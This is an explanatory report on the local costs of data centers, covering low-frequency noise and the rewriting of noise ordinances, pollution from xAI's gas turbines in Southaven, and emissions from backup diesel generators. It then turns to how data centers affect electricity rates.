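Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, dB(A), which discount low pitches because human hearing is less sensitive to them. A-weighting subtracts about 16 dB at 125 Hz and 39 dB at 31.5 Hz. C-weighting, used for dB(C), subtracts almost nothing at 125 Hz and about 3 dB at 31.5 Hz.

Suppose a data center produces a 66 dB hum around 125 Hz and a 48 dB hiss around 1,000 Hz, measured outside a neighbor's house, where the limit is 55 dB(A). The indoor figures below are based on the Nelson Acoustics estimates.

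| | Hum (125 Hz) | Hiss (1,000 Hz) | Total, dB(A) | Total, dB(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the house | 66 dB | 48 dB | 52 | 66 |
| In the bedroom | 47 dB | 23 dB | 32 | 47 |

The site meets the limit with 3 dB to spare. In the bedroom, the hum is still about 25 dB above the faintest sound a typical young adult can hear at that pitch, and most of the hiss that partly masked it outdoors is gone. Nelson Acoustics reports that the total noise level there also slightly exceeds the 30 dB(A) that the World Health Organization recommends for sleep.

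A limit set in dB(C) would count the hum almost in full. Another option is to compare the dB(C) and dB(A) readings. Under a German standard that Bray and Dominici recommend as a screen, a gap of about 20 dB or more is a sign that dB(A) alone is inadequate. The gap in the example is only 14 dB. Even a pure 125 Hz tone with no hiss would show a gap of only about 16 dB, because the two weightings differ by that much at that pitch. The test works for rumble below about 90 Hz but can miss the hum of fans and transformers.

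Tonal penalties deal with this better. Under international standards, an assessor adds 3 to 6 dB to the measured level if the noise contains an audible tone, because people find tones more annoying than broadband noise of the same level. A 6 dB penalty would raise the example from 52 to 58 dB(A), and the site would fail. The assessor still has to detect the tone, and a simple survey method requires a 15 dB difference between neighboring frequency bands at low pitches. Bray and Dominici therefore call for a finer analysis of the spectrum.

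Many noise limits were meant for intermittent sounds such as parties and barking dogs, not constant noise. In its memo, Nelson Acoustics converts a constant 55 dB(A) into a day-night average, which adds 10 dB to sound at night, and gets 62. It considers anything above 55 on that scale incompatible with suburban living. A moderate amount of low-frequency noise raises the effective figure to 65. At that level, Nelson Acoustics forecasts that 40 percent of suburban residents would be highly annoyed while the noise was new and 25 percent in the long term. For rural areas, the forecasts are 55 and 40 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because the forecasts adapt methods that researchers developed largely for traffic noise, but a legal limit of 55 dB(A) clearly gives residents weak protection against constant noise.

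### What the measurements show

Bray and Dominici, of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, set out to find every named hyperscale or similar data center with a published sound level or spectrum. They searched three research databases through July 2026, then planning records, lawsuits, company publications and news archives. They graded each figure by where it came from:

1. Peer-reviewed studies with calibrated, high-grade instruments and published spectra
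2. Government, regulatory or legal records
3. Consultants' reports with calibrated instruments
4. Journalism that reports measurements
5. Uncalibrated readings by residents

They found nothing in the top grade. The table gives their main entries.

| Site | Reported noise | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi | 39–70 dB(A) in a mayor's readings; a lawsuit alleges more than 70 at homes' property lines | 2, 4, 5 |
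| Amazon, Great Oak, Virginia | Up to 65 dB(A) at night; about 48–55 after new fans | 2, 4, 5 |
| CyrusOne, Chandler, Arizona | Background of about 45–50 dB; a tone at 630–1,000 Hz | 4 |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51–53 dB(A) at a home's property line | 4 |
| Atlas Power, near Williston, North Dakota | Disputed readings; a tone at 118 Hz | 4, 5 |
| Microsoft, Kemps Creek, Australia | 75–77 dB(A) one meter from a generator; 56 two meters from a transformer | 3 |

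The levels range from 39 to above 70 dB(A), but averaging them would be meaningless because some people measured beside a machine and others at a property line, for different lengths of time and with instruments of different quality. Close readings also don't reliably predict levels farther away. At the Microsoft site, the generator's level fell from 75–77 dB(A) to 52–58 dB(A) at 20 to 60 meters, while the rule for a small source would predict roughly 39 to 51 dB(A).

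Sites also mostly enter the record because somebody complained, so the review cannot show whether most data centers are quiet or have just not been measured. It contains almost nothing on Google, Meta or Oracle. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put reported noise levels in communities at 40 to 59 dB(A), but this range also rests on scattered local measurements.

The noise varies less in pitch than in level. Wherever Bray and Dominici found spectral detail, people were complaining about a steady tone, which was low-pitched everywhere except Chandler. Switching to dB(C) would do little for Chandler, because dB(A) already registers its tone well, but a tonal penalty could help both there and at the sites with low-pitched tones. By contrast, at the Vantage site, which runs gas turbines continuously, residents report hum and vibration even though a county supervisor's readings were below the 55 dB(A)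 limit.

### Great Oak

Great Oak, a subdivision of 291 homes in Prince William County, is about 600 feet from four Amazon data center buildings, which together have 424 exhaust fans and 88 backup diesel generators. Residents first reported the noise in April 2022. InsideNoVa's *Cutting through the noise* (2022) covered the early complaints, which included lost sleep and migraines.

According to Dale Browne, who represented the residents, shrouds around the fans reduced the noise by only about 1 dB(A) (*AWS Data Center (Tanner Way) Impacts on Great Oak*, 2024). Amazon then replaced fan blades and motors and changed the control software, finishing in August 2023. The residents' readings fell from 58–65 to 48–55 dB(A), a drop of about 10 dB, which roughly halves the loudness. Bray and Dominici cite a community estimate of $30 million for the retrofit. If that is right, the retrofit cost about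 $103,000 per home in the subdivision.

The reduction was large, but it did not end the dispute. Browne also counted 212 of 412 night readings above the legal limit between August 2023 and April 2024. That count is hard to reconcile with a range of 48–55 dB(A), since the night limit was 55. The residents changed meters and locations partway through, so their records are better evidence that the noise fell than of exactly how often it exceeded the limit.

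In October 2024 Amazon finished lining the air-intake louvers of three buildings with sound-absorbing material, which it expected to remove a remaining screech. The residents' later sound spectrum still had low-frequency peaks at 70, 112 and 129 Hz. Carlos Yanes, the neighbor whose family had mostly stopped using its upper floor, wrote ten days after the work ended that the noise indoors had become worse. Removing a screech can make a hum easier to notice, but we can't tell from one household's notes whether the hum itself grew louder. Another household spent more than $20,000 on new windows that didn't help, possibly because the low tones were also coming through the walls.

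*Site Visit Data and Observations* (Nelson, 2025), by the county's consultant, partly supported the residents. It describes the low tones, especially one at 90 Hz, as probably audible indoors but too weak to cause vibration that people could feel. Yet Potomac Local's *Data center noise still shakes homes in Great Oak* (2025) reported that residents told the county the noise shook their homes. Nelson thought they might have learned to pick out the sound when it was louder, and might sometimes mistake traffic for it. *Great Oak Status* (Browne, 2025) objected that a brief test before 5 a.m., with commuters already on the road, could not represent noise that runs all day and night. Browne was right that a short visit cannot establish how often the noise is bad, though Nelson's concern about traffic is also valid because a resident's meter cannot separate a fan from a truck. The gap between the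 residents' dB(C) and dB(A) readings averaged 15.2 dB, so the 20 dB test would not have flagged the noise at Great Oak.

More data centers could cancel much of the noise reduction from the retrofit. Browne's map shows as many as 25 data centers built, under construction or planned around the subdivision. If each were as loud at the homes as one of Amazon's four, the total noise level would rise by about 8 dB. The real increase should be smaller because many would be farther away, but a limit that applies to each operator separately does not cap their combined noise.

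### Sleep and health

Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study of health among people exposed to data center noise, so the nearest evidence comes from research on other kinds of noise. World Health Organization reviews link road, rail and aircraft noise to annoyance and disturbed sleep, and the organization recommends keeping road noise below an average of 45 dB outdoors at night. Research on low-frequency noise in general consistently links it to annoyance, with weaker evidence that it affects sleep.

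It is reasonable to expect that a hum audible in a bedroom will disturb some people's sleep, but the evidence does not give a reliable estimate of how many. Traffic noise has peaks that can wake people, separated by quieter gaps, while data center noise is continuous, with few peaks. Estimates based on traffic could therefore overstate how often people wake and understate how much the noise annoys them. Claims about heart disease need even more caution, because the evidence for them comes mainly from transport noise.

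A health study would also have to separate the effects of the noise from those of diesel tests, turbine exhaust, existing traffic and people's feelings about the operator. Annoyance tends to be greater when people think a project was imposed on them unfairly, so two neighborhoods with the same sound level may report different amounts of harm, though the annoyance is real in both. Bray and Dominici propose starting with at least a week of continuous night measurements at three to five sites, with paired meters outside homes and inside bedrooms.

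### Quieter cooling and greater distance

Data centers are easiest to make quiet at the design stage. Bray and Dominici estimate a difference of 15 to 30 dB between the noisiest air-cooled equipment and designs that eliminate or greatly shrink the large fan arrays. This is an engineering estimate for equipment, and nobody has measured such a difference at neighboring homes. Liquid cooling removes heat from the chips with much less air, but most sites still need some outdoor fans to release that heat, and some designs use more water.

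Slower fans also reduce noise. A fan's sound energy rises with roughly the fifth power of its speed, so running it at 80 percent speed lowers the level by about 5 dB. Because it also moves 20 percent less air, the site would need a quarter more fans, which would add back 1 dB and leave a net reduction of about 4 dB. However, the 118 Hz tone would fall to about 94 Hz, where a house blocks slightly less of it.

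Unlike barriers, distance reduces noise at every pitch. To match the 10 dB reduction that Amazon achieved at Great Oak, a small source 600 feet away would have to move to about 1,900 feet, and a large campus would have to move even farther. Setbacks that large use a lot of land and can't help once the buildings are standing. Most communities that Prince William County's consultants contacted said that changing their zoning had done more to control noise from new data centers than changing their noise ordinance.

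### Rewriting the noise rules

Prince William County tried to limit data center noise through its ordinance. In a memo, Nelson Acoustics recommended separate limits for nine frequency bands, which together come to 43 dB(A) at night, 12 dB below the existing limit. The memo forecast that long-term high annoyance in suburbs would fall from 25 to 10 percent. *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, reports that county staff then proposed raising all the limits by 6 dB (Turner, 2026). An increase of 6 dB allows four times as much sound energy.

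The supervisors disbanded the residents' advisory group on October 7, 2025, and soon took up a different version of the noise ordinance by Supervisor Kenny Boddye, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William County supervisors expedite vote on data center noise rules* (2025). Boddye's version passed 5–2 and took effect on May 1, 2026. It sets limits in dB(C) and keeps the frequency bands only as a diagnostic aid. In *Boddye's Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, Boddye argues that the earlier draft would have been expensive to enforce, hard to defend in court and harmful to ordinary businesses such as an ice rink. Turner quotes an email in which a county official said that data center representatives understood the earlier proposal "won't impact their business" and worried about the message it sent.

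Boddye's concern about enforcement has some basis. Nelson Acoustics explains that an inspector cannot isolate a source unless it raises the total by at least 3 dB, so no limit can be enforced against noise quieter than the background. The consultant's measurements in neighborhoods without data center noise imply a typical night level of about 52 dB(C), so the night limit of 45 dB(C) that Browne wanted would often have been unenforceable. This problem weakens the case for the residents' limit but not for the consultant's, which already allowed for the background.

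Under the new rule, Prince William County aims to test within 48 to 72 hours of a complaint, according to its *Steady Tonal Noise*. A single visit can miss the problem because the noise changes with the weather. Business Insider's *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024) reported that residents near one Loudoun County site cooled with outside air say it is loudest at about 50°F and quiet above 70°F. Penalties begin with civil fines and rise to a Class 3 misdemeanor, for which state law caps the fine at $500. An operator facing a $30 million retrofit would have little financial reason to comply unless it feared a lawsuit or needed the county's approval for its next building. That approval now matters more because the supervisors voted in September 2026 to end by-right approvals for data centers, as Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously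 votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

Prince William's standard is weak, but Turner considers it the strictest in Virginia. Of the 73 noise rules Turner read, 40 set no numerical limit and only eight mention tonal sound. Loudoun County staff estimated in 2016 that regulating tones would cost $1,000 for software and training, but warned that it could put the county at a disadvantage in attracting data centers. The county did not regulate them. All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the county was reviewing new zoning rules aimed partly at low-frequency noise.

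Turner proposes measuring background noise at every site before construction, which no Virginia locality requires. This would cost a few thousand dollars per project and would not reduce the noise from the data center. But at Great Oak it would have given Amazon, the county and the residents a shared baseline, instead of several years of argument over whose readings to believe.

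## Air pollution from on-site turbines and generators

Exhaust from a data center's gas turbines can harm people several states away, far beyond the neighbors disturbed by the noise. Developers install the turbines mainly to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, since trailer-mounted units can arrive within months. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a tally in which planned US gas capacity that would directly power data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. That exceeds the 148 gigawatts of grid connections that the Berkeley forecast implies for 2030, so developers will probably leave much of it unbuilt.

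Nearly half of the proposed equipment is piston engines or simple-cycle turbines, which vent their hot exhaust straight into the air. Combined-cycle plants use the heat in their exhaust to generate more electricity, so they pollute less per megawatt-hour.

### How the exhaust spreads

A turbine's hot flame makes some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, mostly nitric oxide. Ozone in the outdoor air then converts much of the nitric oxide into nitrogen dioxide, a lung irritant that studies link to childhood asthma. Qiang and colleagues model the conversion with a time scale of 15 minutes. In a light wind of 3 meters per second, the exhaust travels about 2.7 kilometers in that time, so much of the nitrogen dioxide forms over nearby neighborhoods.

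Over the next several hours, further reactions turn nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which combines with ammonia in the air to form nitrate particles, a component of fine particulate matter (PM2.5). PM2.5 gets deep into the lungs and raises the risk of early death. By the time the particles form, the wind may have carried the exhaust across a state line.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The system injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which converts the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A little ammonia escapes and can also form particles.

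### What satellites recorded at Southaven

The best-documented case is a fleet of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile south of the Tennessee line. The turbines power Colossus 2, a Memphis data center belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and capacity reached about 1.5 gigawatts in May 2026 and 1.8 in July. Of the 68 turbines delivered, 14 have selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The other 54 inject water to cool the flame and emit more than ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour.

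Qiang and colleagues used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. For each scan, they took the average amount of nitrogen dioxide above the area within 5 kilometers of the turbines. They then subtracted the average for similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away, which removes pollution common to the whole region. They compared this local excess, E, with its value at the same hour and date in the two previous years:

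change = E(2026) − [E(2024) + E(2025)] / 2

From April to July, the local excess rose by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66 × 10¹⁵), or about 49 percent of the earlier average over the area. The increase was 2.69 × 10¹⁵ in August and September, when the fleet was larger. Calmer winds explain about a third of the difference.

A satellite measures nitrogen dioxide through several miles of air, so the increase in what people breathed at street level could be larger or smaller than 49 percent.

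To find out how unusual the increase was, the team used a different satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to compare 656 urban locations with their own histories. Each location's score is its change in pollution divided by its normal year-to-year variation plus the measurement error. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere from 2020 to 2025 was 2.68. In a separate nationwide search that ranked places by pollution level rather than by increase, Southaven came ninth, behind cities and industrial areas that have been polluted for years.

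Several checks point to the turbines as the cause:

- The increase was small while the fleet was small, and each additional 100 megawatts of turbines without SCR added about 0.16 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter.
- The extra nitrogen dioxide lay downwind of the turbines and built up on calm days, as it would around a new local source.
- Two other gas plants operate nearby, one of them only 1.5 kilometers away, but they would have needed about 75 times their actual emissions to produce the increase.
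- Construction equipment is an unlikely cause because the satellites detected no increase while crews were building at the site before the turbines came, or at a large data center site in Louisiana.
- In 15 other cities covered by the same scans, the spring increase was never statistically significant.

Any one of these could mislead, but it is hard to think of another source that would fit all of them.

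### Who lives under the hotspot

About 116,000 people, including about 30,000 children, live where the increase averaged at least 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter from April to September. The cutoff is a judgment call. Doubling it reduces the count to 81,000, and halving it raises the count to 156,000. Two-thirds of the 116,000 live in Tennessee, whose voters have no say over Mississippi's regulators.

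| | Black residents | Below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Tennessee side | 93% | 31% |
| Mississippi side | 45% | 19% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

Pollution increased more in neighborhoods with more Black or poor residents, but the link disappears once the analysis accounts for distance and direction from xAI's turbines. The disparity arises because the exhaust reached southern Memphis, where most residents are Black. Residents there breathe the pollution regardless of why xAI chose the site, and the satellite data cannot explain that choice.

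The hotspot has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The nearest in Tennessee is 25 kilometers away and had reported no data for 2026 by May, while the nearest in Arkansas is 28 kilometers away. Mississippi's only monitor with data for 2026 is about 530 kilometers from the site. The turbines also lack continuous emission monitors, so nobody can use official readings to check whether the air in these neighborhoods meets the federal standard.

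### Estimating the deaths

Qiang and colleagues estimated the fleet's emissions from each turbine's capacity, emission rate and running hours, which xAI's consultant had reported for June 2026. Their estimate averages 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* cites an allegation of more than 5,000 tons. The gap may be mostly due to running time, since the turbines ran for about half the possible hours in June. The estimate also assumes 80 percent load. At full power all year, the turbines would emit roughly 5,000 tons.

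A model called InMAP then calculated where the nitrate particles would go and how many people would breathe them. The main estimate is 4.4 premature deaths a year. At $11.3 million per death, the value used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the damage comes to $49 million a year. Other models and assumptions give different results.

| Model and assumption | Deaths per year | Share outside Mississippi |
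|---|---|---|
| InMAP, main estimate | 4.4 | 82% |
| InMAP, exhaust released at ground level | 5.4 | 76% |
| InMAP, stronger link between particles and deaths | 8.5 | 82% |
| InMAP, people aged 65 and over only | 3.4 | Not reported |
| AP4, exhaust released at ground level | 6.0 | 97% |
| AP4, exhaust released higher up | 4.4 | Not reported |
| EASIUR | 1.5 | No state figures |

The highest estimate is almost six times the lowest, so "a few deaths a year" describes the evidence better than 4.4. These are statistical estimates, and no doctor could attribute a particular death to the turbines. They cover only nitrate particles, leaving out ozone, particles emitted directly from the stack, and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, including childhood asthma. They therefore omit much of the likely harm to the people living closest.

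In the main estimate, 35 percent of the deaths occur in Tennessee, 18 percent in Mississippi and 47 percent in other states. Only half occur within about 150 kilometers of the turbines. Southaven's location on the state border explains only part of why most of the deaths occur outside Mississippi. If the same fleet ran in Abilene, Texas, nearly 200 kilometers from the nearest state line, InMAP estimates that only 26 percent of the deaths would occur in Texas.

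Nitrogen oxides from the Southaven fleet do 3.6 times as much damage per megawatt-hour as those from the regional grid. When sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the InMAP model's main estimates of damage from the two sources are about equal, because coal plants still supply part of the grid's power. The turbines may therefore be no worse for the country's health than grid power, even though they have moved pollution into southern Memphis. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, the fleet would do less damage than the grid under every model.

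### What "temporary" means

Mississippi exempts mobile sources of pollution from the construction and operating permits that a power plant needs. In a letter of July 29, 2025, the state's environmental agency told xAI that its turbines would qualify if they stood on movable chassis and stayed less than 12 months. A separate federal rule of January 2026 treats turbines that stay at one site for up to 24 months as temporary, and allows new gas turbines in that category to emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million (ppm) in their exhaust. The permit for a permanent power plant that xAI is building on the same land requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and limits nitrogen oxides to 2 ppm.

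The state's time limit applies to each turbine separately, so a site can run for much longer than the limit by using a series of turbines. Under the latest deadlines, turbines will have been in Southaven for nearly two years when the last ones must stop in July 2027. Authorization ends first for the cleanest turbines, the 14 with SCR, on December 31, 2026, while most of those without it can stay until between March and July. This will raise the authorized fleet's average emission rate by about 16 percent in January. The state order bars new mobile turbines after July 15, 2026, but does not cap the fleet's total emissions.

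The turbines last for decades. The company that leases them to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. South Australia bought nine similar turbines for an emergency power plant in 2017, and by 2022 they had moved to two other power stations under 25-year leases.

### Does SCR pay for itself?

Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how many years of use the calculation includes and whose health it counts. Qiang and colleagues use this ratio, leaving aside escaped ammonia:

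benefit-cost ratio = (B × L × A) / (K + O × A)

A ratio above 1 means that the benefits exceed the costs. The inputs below are for fitting SCR to the equivalent of 29 Southaven turbines when new, in 2019 dollars:

- B is the health damage avoided each year: $23.8 million in all states, of which $4.32 million is in Mississippi.
- K is the initial cost, $96.7 million.
- O is the annual running cost, $5.28 million.
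- A converts a yearly amount into today's value at a 7 percent discount rate. It is 0.93 for one year, 1.81 for two and 12.41 for thirty.
- L is 0.816, a reduction for the delay before cleaner air prevents deaths.

For one year, the benefits of SCR in all states are 23.8 × 0.816 × 0.93, or about $18 million. The costs are 96.7 + 5.28 × 0.93, or about $102 million, so the benefits are about 18% of the costs.

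| Period | Cost | Benefit, all states | Ratio | Benefit, Mississippi only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $102 million | $18 million | 0.18 | $3 million | 0.03 |
| 2 years | $106 million | $35 million | 0.33 | $6 million | 0.06 |
| 30 years | $162 million | $241 million | 1.49 | $44 million | 0.27 |

If a Mississippi official counted only one year of benefits to Mississippi residents, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would cost about 30 times as much as its benefits are worth. Counting the whole country raises the benefit-to-cost ratio to just 0.18, and counting 30 years of benefits in Mississippi alone raises it to 0.27. The benefits exceed the cost only when the calculation includes both the turbine's whole working life and everyone downwind, in which case SCR breaks even after nine or ten years.

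The 30-year result is less secure than the paper's abstract implies. The ratio is only about 0.5 with the EASIUR model, and it is also below 1, at 0.8 to 0.9, for a turbine that spends its life at one sparsely populated site in Texas. But adding the benefits of lower ozone raises the main result to at least 1.8, and a 3 percent discount rate raises it above 2. Over 30 years, SCR is probably worthwhile for turbines that run near cities, but doubtful for those that run mostly in remote places.

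The calculation also gives little support for requiring SCR on the turbines already in Southaven if both the turbines and the SCR equipment will stop running in 2027, because the benefits by then would cover less than 8 percent of the cost. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site, so that its first buyer has reason to install SCR. A federal proposal for standards on mobile turbines entered White House review in October 2026. Running the cleanest turbines first would cost less than SCR and prevent 20 to 34 percent of the estimated deaths with no new equipment, but the state order does not require it.

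### The case for the turbines

xAI's defense rests largely on the state's letter. The company says it relied on the regulator's view that the turbines were mobile and temporary, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Opponents reply that each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes. Their size does not settle the matter, because equipment can be enormous and still move, as the South Australian turbines did.

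The EPA was more lenient with temporary turbines for practical reasons. It accepted the argument that the complexity of SCR would defeat the purpose of bringing in power quickly. It also considers SCR poor value for equipment that spends long periods in storage or on the road. The short-stay figures above support the point about value, but the argument about speed is weaker in Southaven, where seven of the first eight turbines to arrive already had SCR.

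Supporters also cite jobs and defense. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported that Governor Tate Reeves asked the court to protect "vital state and national interests" and pointed to about $20 billion of xAI investment in Mississippi. A Defense Department official warned that losing the data center's power would hurt the military. These arguments support keeping Colossus 2 running, but they do not explain why most of its turbines lack a pollution control that 14 of them have.

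### The earlier turbines in Memphis

xAI had already used mobile turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center. It is a few miles from Boxtown, a neighborhood where 90 percent of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026) said that the EPA had ruled xAI's use of 35 turbines there illegal. This probably refers to the general turbine standards that the agency published that month, which apply to the whole industry and are not a penalty against one company.

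The evidence on air quality is also weaker than in Southaven. A University of Tennessee study for Time magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide rose 79 percent after the data center began operating. Qiang and colleagues found a small rise in the average there in late 2024, barely distinguishable from zero, and could not separate the turbines' effect from that of a large gas plant about a mile away. A peak can rise sharply without changing the average much, so both findings may be correct.

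In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 that requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and a limit of 2 ppm. The turbines are the same model as the 14 with SCR in Southaven. A few miles south of Colossus 1, Mississippi let xAI run dozens of turbines without SCR or a 2 ppm limit.

### Permits and lawsuits

Mississippi issued the permit for the permanent Southaven plant in March 2026. The permit covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.24 gigawatts. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, and two other groups appealed it in April.

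The NAACP also sued xAI in April over the temporary turbines under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets private groups bring "citizen suits" against suspected violators. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint concerned 27 turbines and that court filings put the number at 57 by June. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost xAI about $45 million. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

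In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's pollution case against xAI, and it later said that the head of the EPA supported the request (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026). In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the lawsuit but ruled that it could not end the case on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

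On October 30, 2026, Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan and that the state's letter does not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Still, the ruling rejects the exemption the company relied on. It could worry operators in other states that define mobile sources the same way, although it does not bind courts there.

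### Backup diesel generators

Many data centers have no turbines but keep rows of diesel generators for power cuts. In Northern Virginia, most of these generators are Tier 2 models, which lack the advanced exhaust treatment of Tier 4 models. By the end of 2024, permits allowed Virginia's data center generators to emit about 13,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Actual emissions are far lower because the generators seldom run.

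*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early estimate of the health effects, which the team has since revised. The team assumed that Virginia's generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow and used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate 13 to 19 deaths a year across the country, about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms, and a total health cost of $220 million to $300 million.

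The results are proportional to the 10 percent figure. Reported emissions at Virginia data centers in 2023 were about 7 percent of the permitted amount and came mostly from testing and maintenance. At some data centers in Quincy, Washington, emissions ranged from 3 to 12 percent of the permitted amount. The table applies each percentage to Virginia's generators.

| Share of permitted emissions | Basis | Deaths per year | Health cost per year |
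|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Lowest figure from Quincy | 4–6 | $66–90 million |
| 7% | Virginia, 2023 | 9–13 | $154–210 million |
| 10% | Assumption by Han and colleagues | 13–19 | $220–300 million |
| 12% | Highest figure from Quincy | 16–23 | $264–360 million |
| 100% | Every generator at its limit | 130–190 | $2.2–3.0 billion |

For an ordinary recent year in Virginia, 7 percent of permitted emissions is the better figure, and using it lowers the estimate by about a third. Han and colleagues chose 10 percent partly because generators may run more in the future. The EPA has said that data centers may run them for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid outside emergencies, if their permits allow it, in addition to the 10 to 20 hours that maintenance often takes. If 15 hours of testing produce 7 percent of permitted emissions, another 50 hours at the same rate would bring the total to about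 30 percent, or roughly 40 to 60 deaths a year. Few operators are likely to use all 50 hours, but the rule makes past emissions a less reliable guide to future ones. In a long power cut, a data center could reach its annual limit within days.

The Southaven fleet's 1,900 metric tons are more than twice what all of Virginia's data center generators would emit at 7 percent of their permitted level. The death estimates don't show that the generators are deadlier, because Han and colleagues count more pollutants and mostly assume a stronger link between particles and deaths.

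Pollution from backup generators also crosses state lines. At the 10 percent level, the estimated health cost is about $47 per household a year in Montgomery County, Maryland, compared with $30 in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. These are county averages, so they do not measure how much exhaust reaches a house beside a row of generators during a test.

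## Who pays for the electricity grid

Maryland households that breathe exhaust from Virginia's data centers also help pay for the power lines that serve those data centers. Electricity bills, unlike noise or exhaust, can fall when a data center arrives, because a large new customer helps pay for equipment the grid already has. Whether bills rise or fall depends on how much new equipment the data center needs and who pays for it.

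### How costs become bills

An electricity bill covers the cost of generating power, sending it over high-voltage transmission lines and distributing it through local poles and wires. In most states, a utility recovers its costs through a rate case. It documents its spending before a state commission and asks for rates that cover that spending plus a return on investment, as Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) explains. The commission also decides how much households, businesses and very large customers each pay. Some utilities own their power plants, while others buy power in a wholesale market and pass the price on to customers.

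Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do. At the end of 2024, homes paid an average of 16 cents and commercial customers paid 13, according to the Daily Herald. Part of the gap is fair, because a data center can often connect directly to high-voltage lines without using the local poles and wires. A lower rate therefore doesn't prove that households are subsidizing data centers.

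### When a new customer lowers the rate

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Excluding fuel, its average rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws an average of 228 megawatts then adds 2 TWh of sales a year.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Sales | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
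| Data center adds $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| Data center adds $200 million | $1.2 billion | 12 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Data center adds $400 million | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| Utility spends $100 million, but the data center never opens | $1.1 billion | 10 TWh | 11.0 cents |

The average rate falls only if the new load adds less than $200 million a year in costs, or 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour it buys. If everyone paid the average rate, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would save $7.50 a month in the second row and pay $15 more in the fourth.

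The average rate can also fall while household bills rise, if the data center pays less than the costs it adds. Suppose it adds $150 million of costs and the average rate drops to 9.6 cents. If the data center has negotiated a rate of 6 cents, it contributes only $120 million, and the other customers have to cover the remaining $30 million, which raises their rate to 10.3 cents.

### The evidence that prices fell

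In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centers lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. The study combines federal data on electricity sales and revenue in the 48 contiguous states with a commercial database of data centers. Data centers added 21.3 gigawatts of capacity over the decade.

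Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. Their instrument was the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan. Data centers are built near fiber-optic cables, which often follow those highways, and the 1947 planners did not choose routes based on electricity prices in 2024.

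The calculation has two steps. The first predicts each state's data center capacity from its planned highway miles. The second tests whether household prices were lower where predicted capacity was higher, using roughly this equation:

ln(household revenue) = a × ln(household sales) + b × ln(data center capacity) + controls

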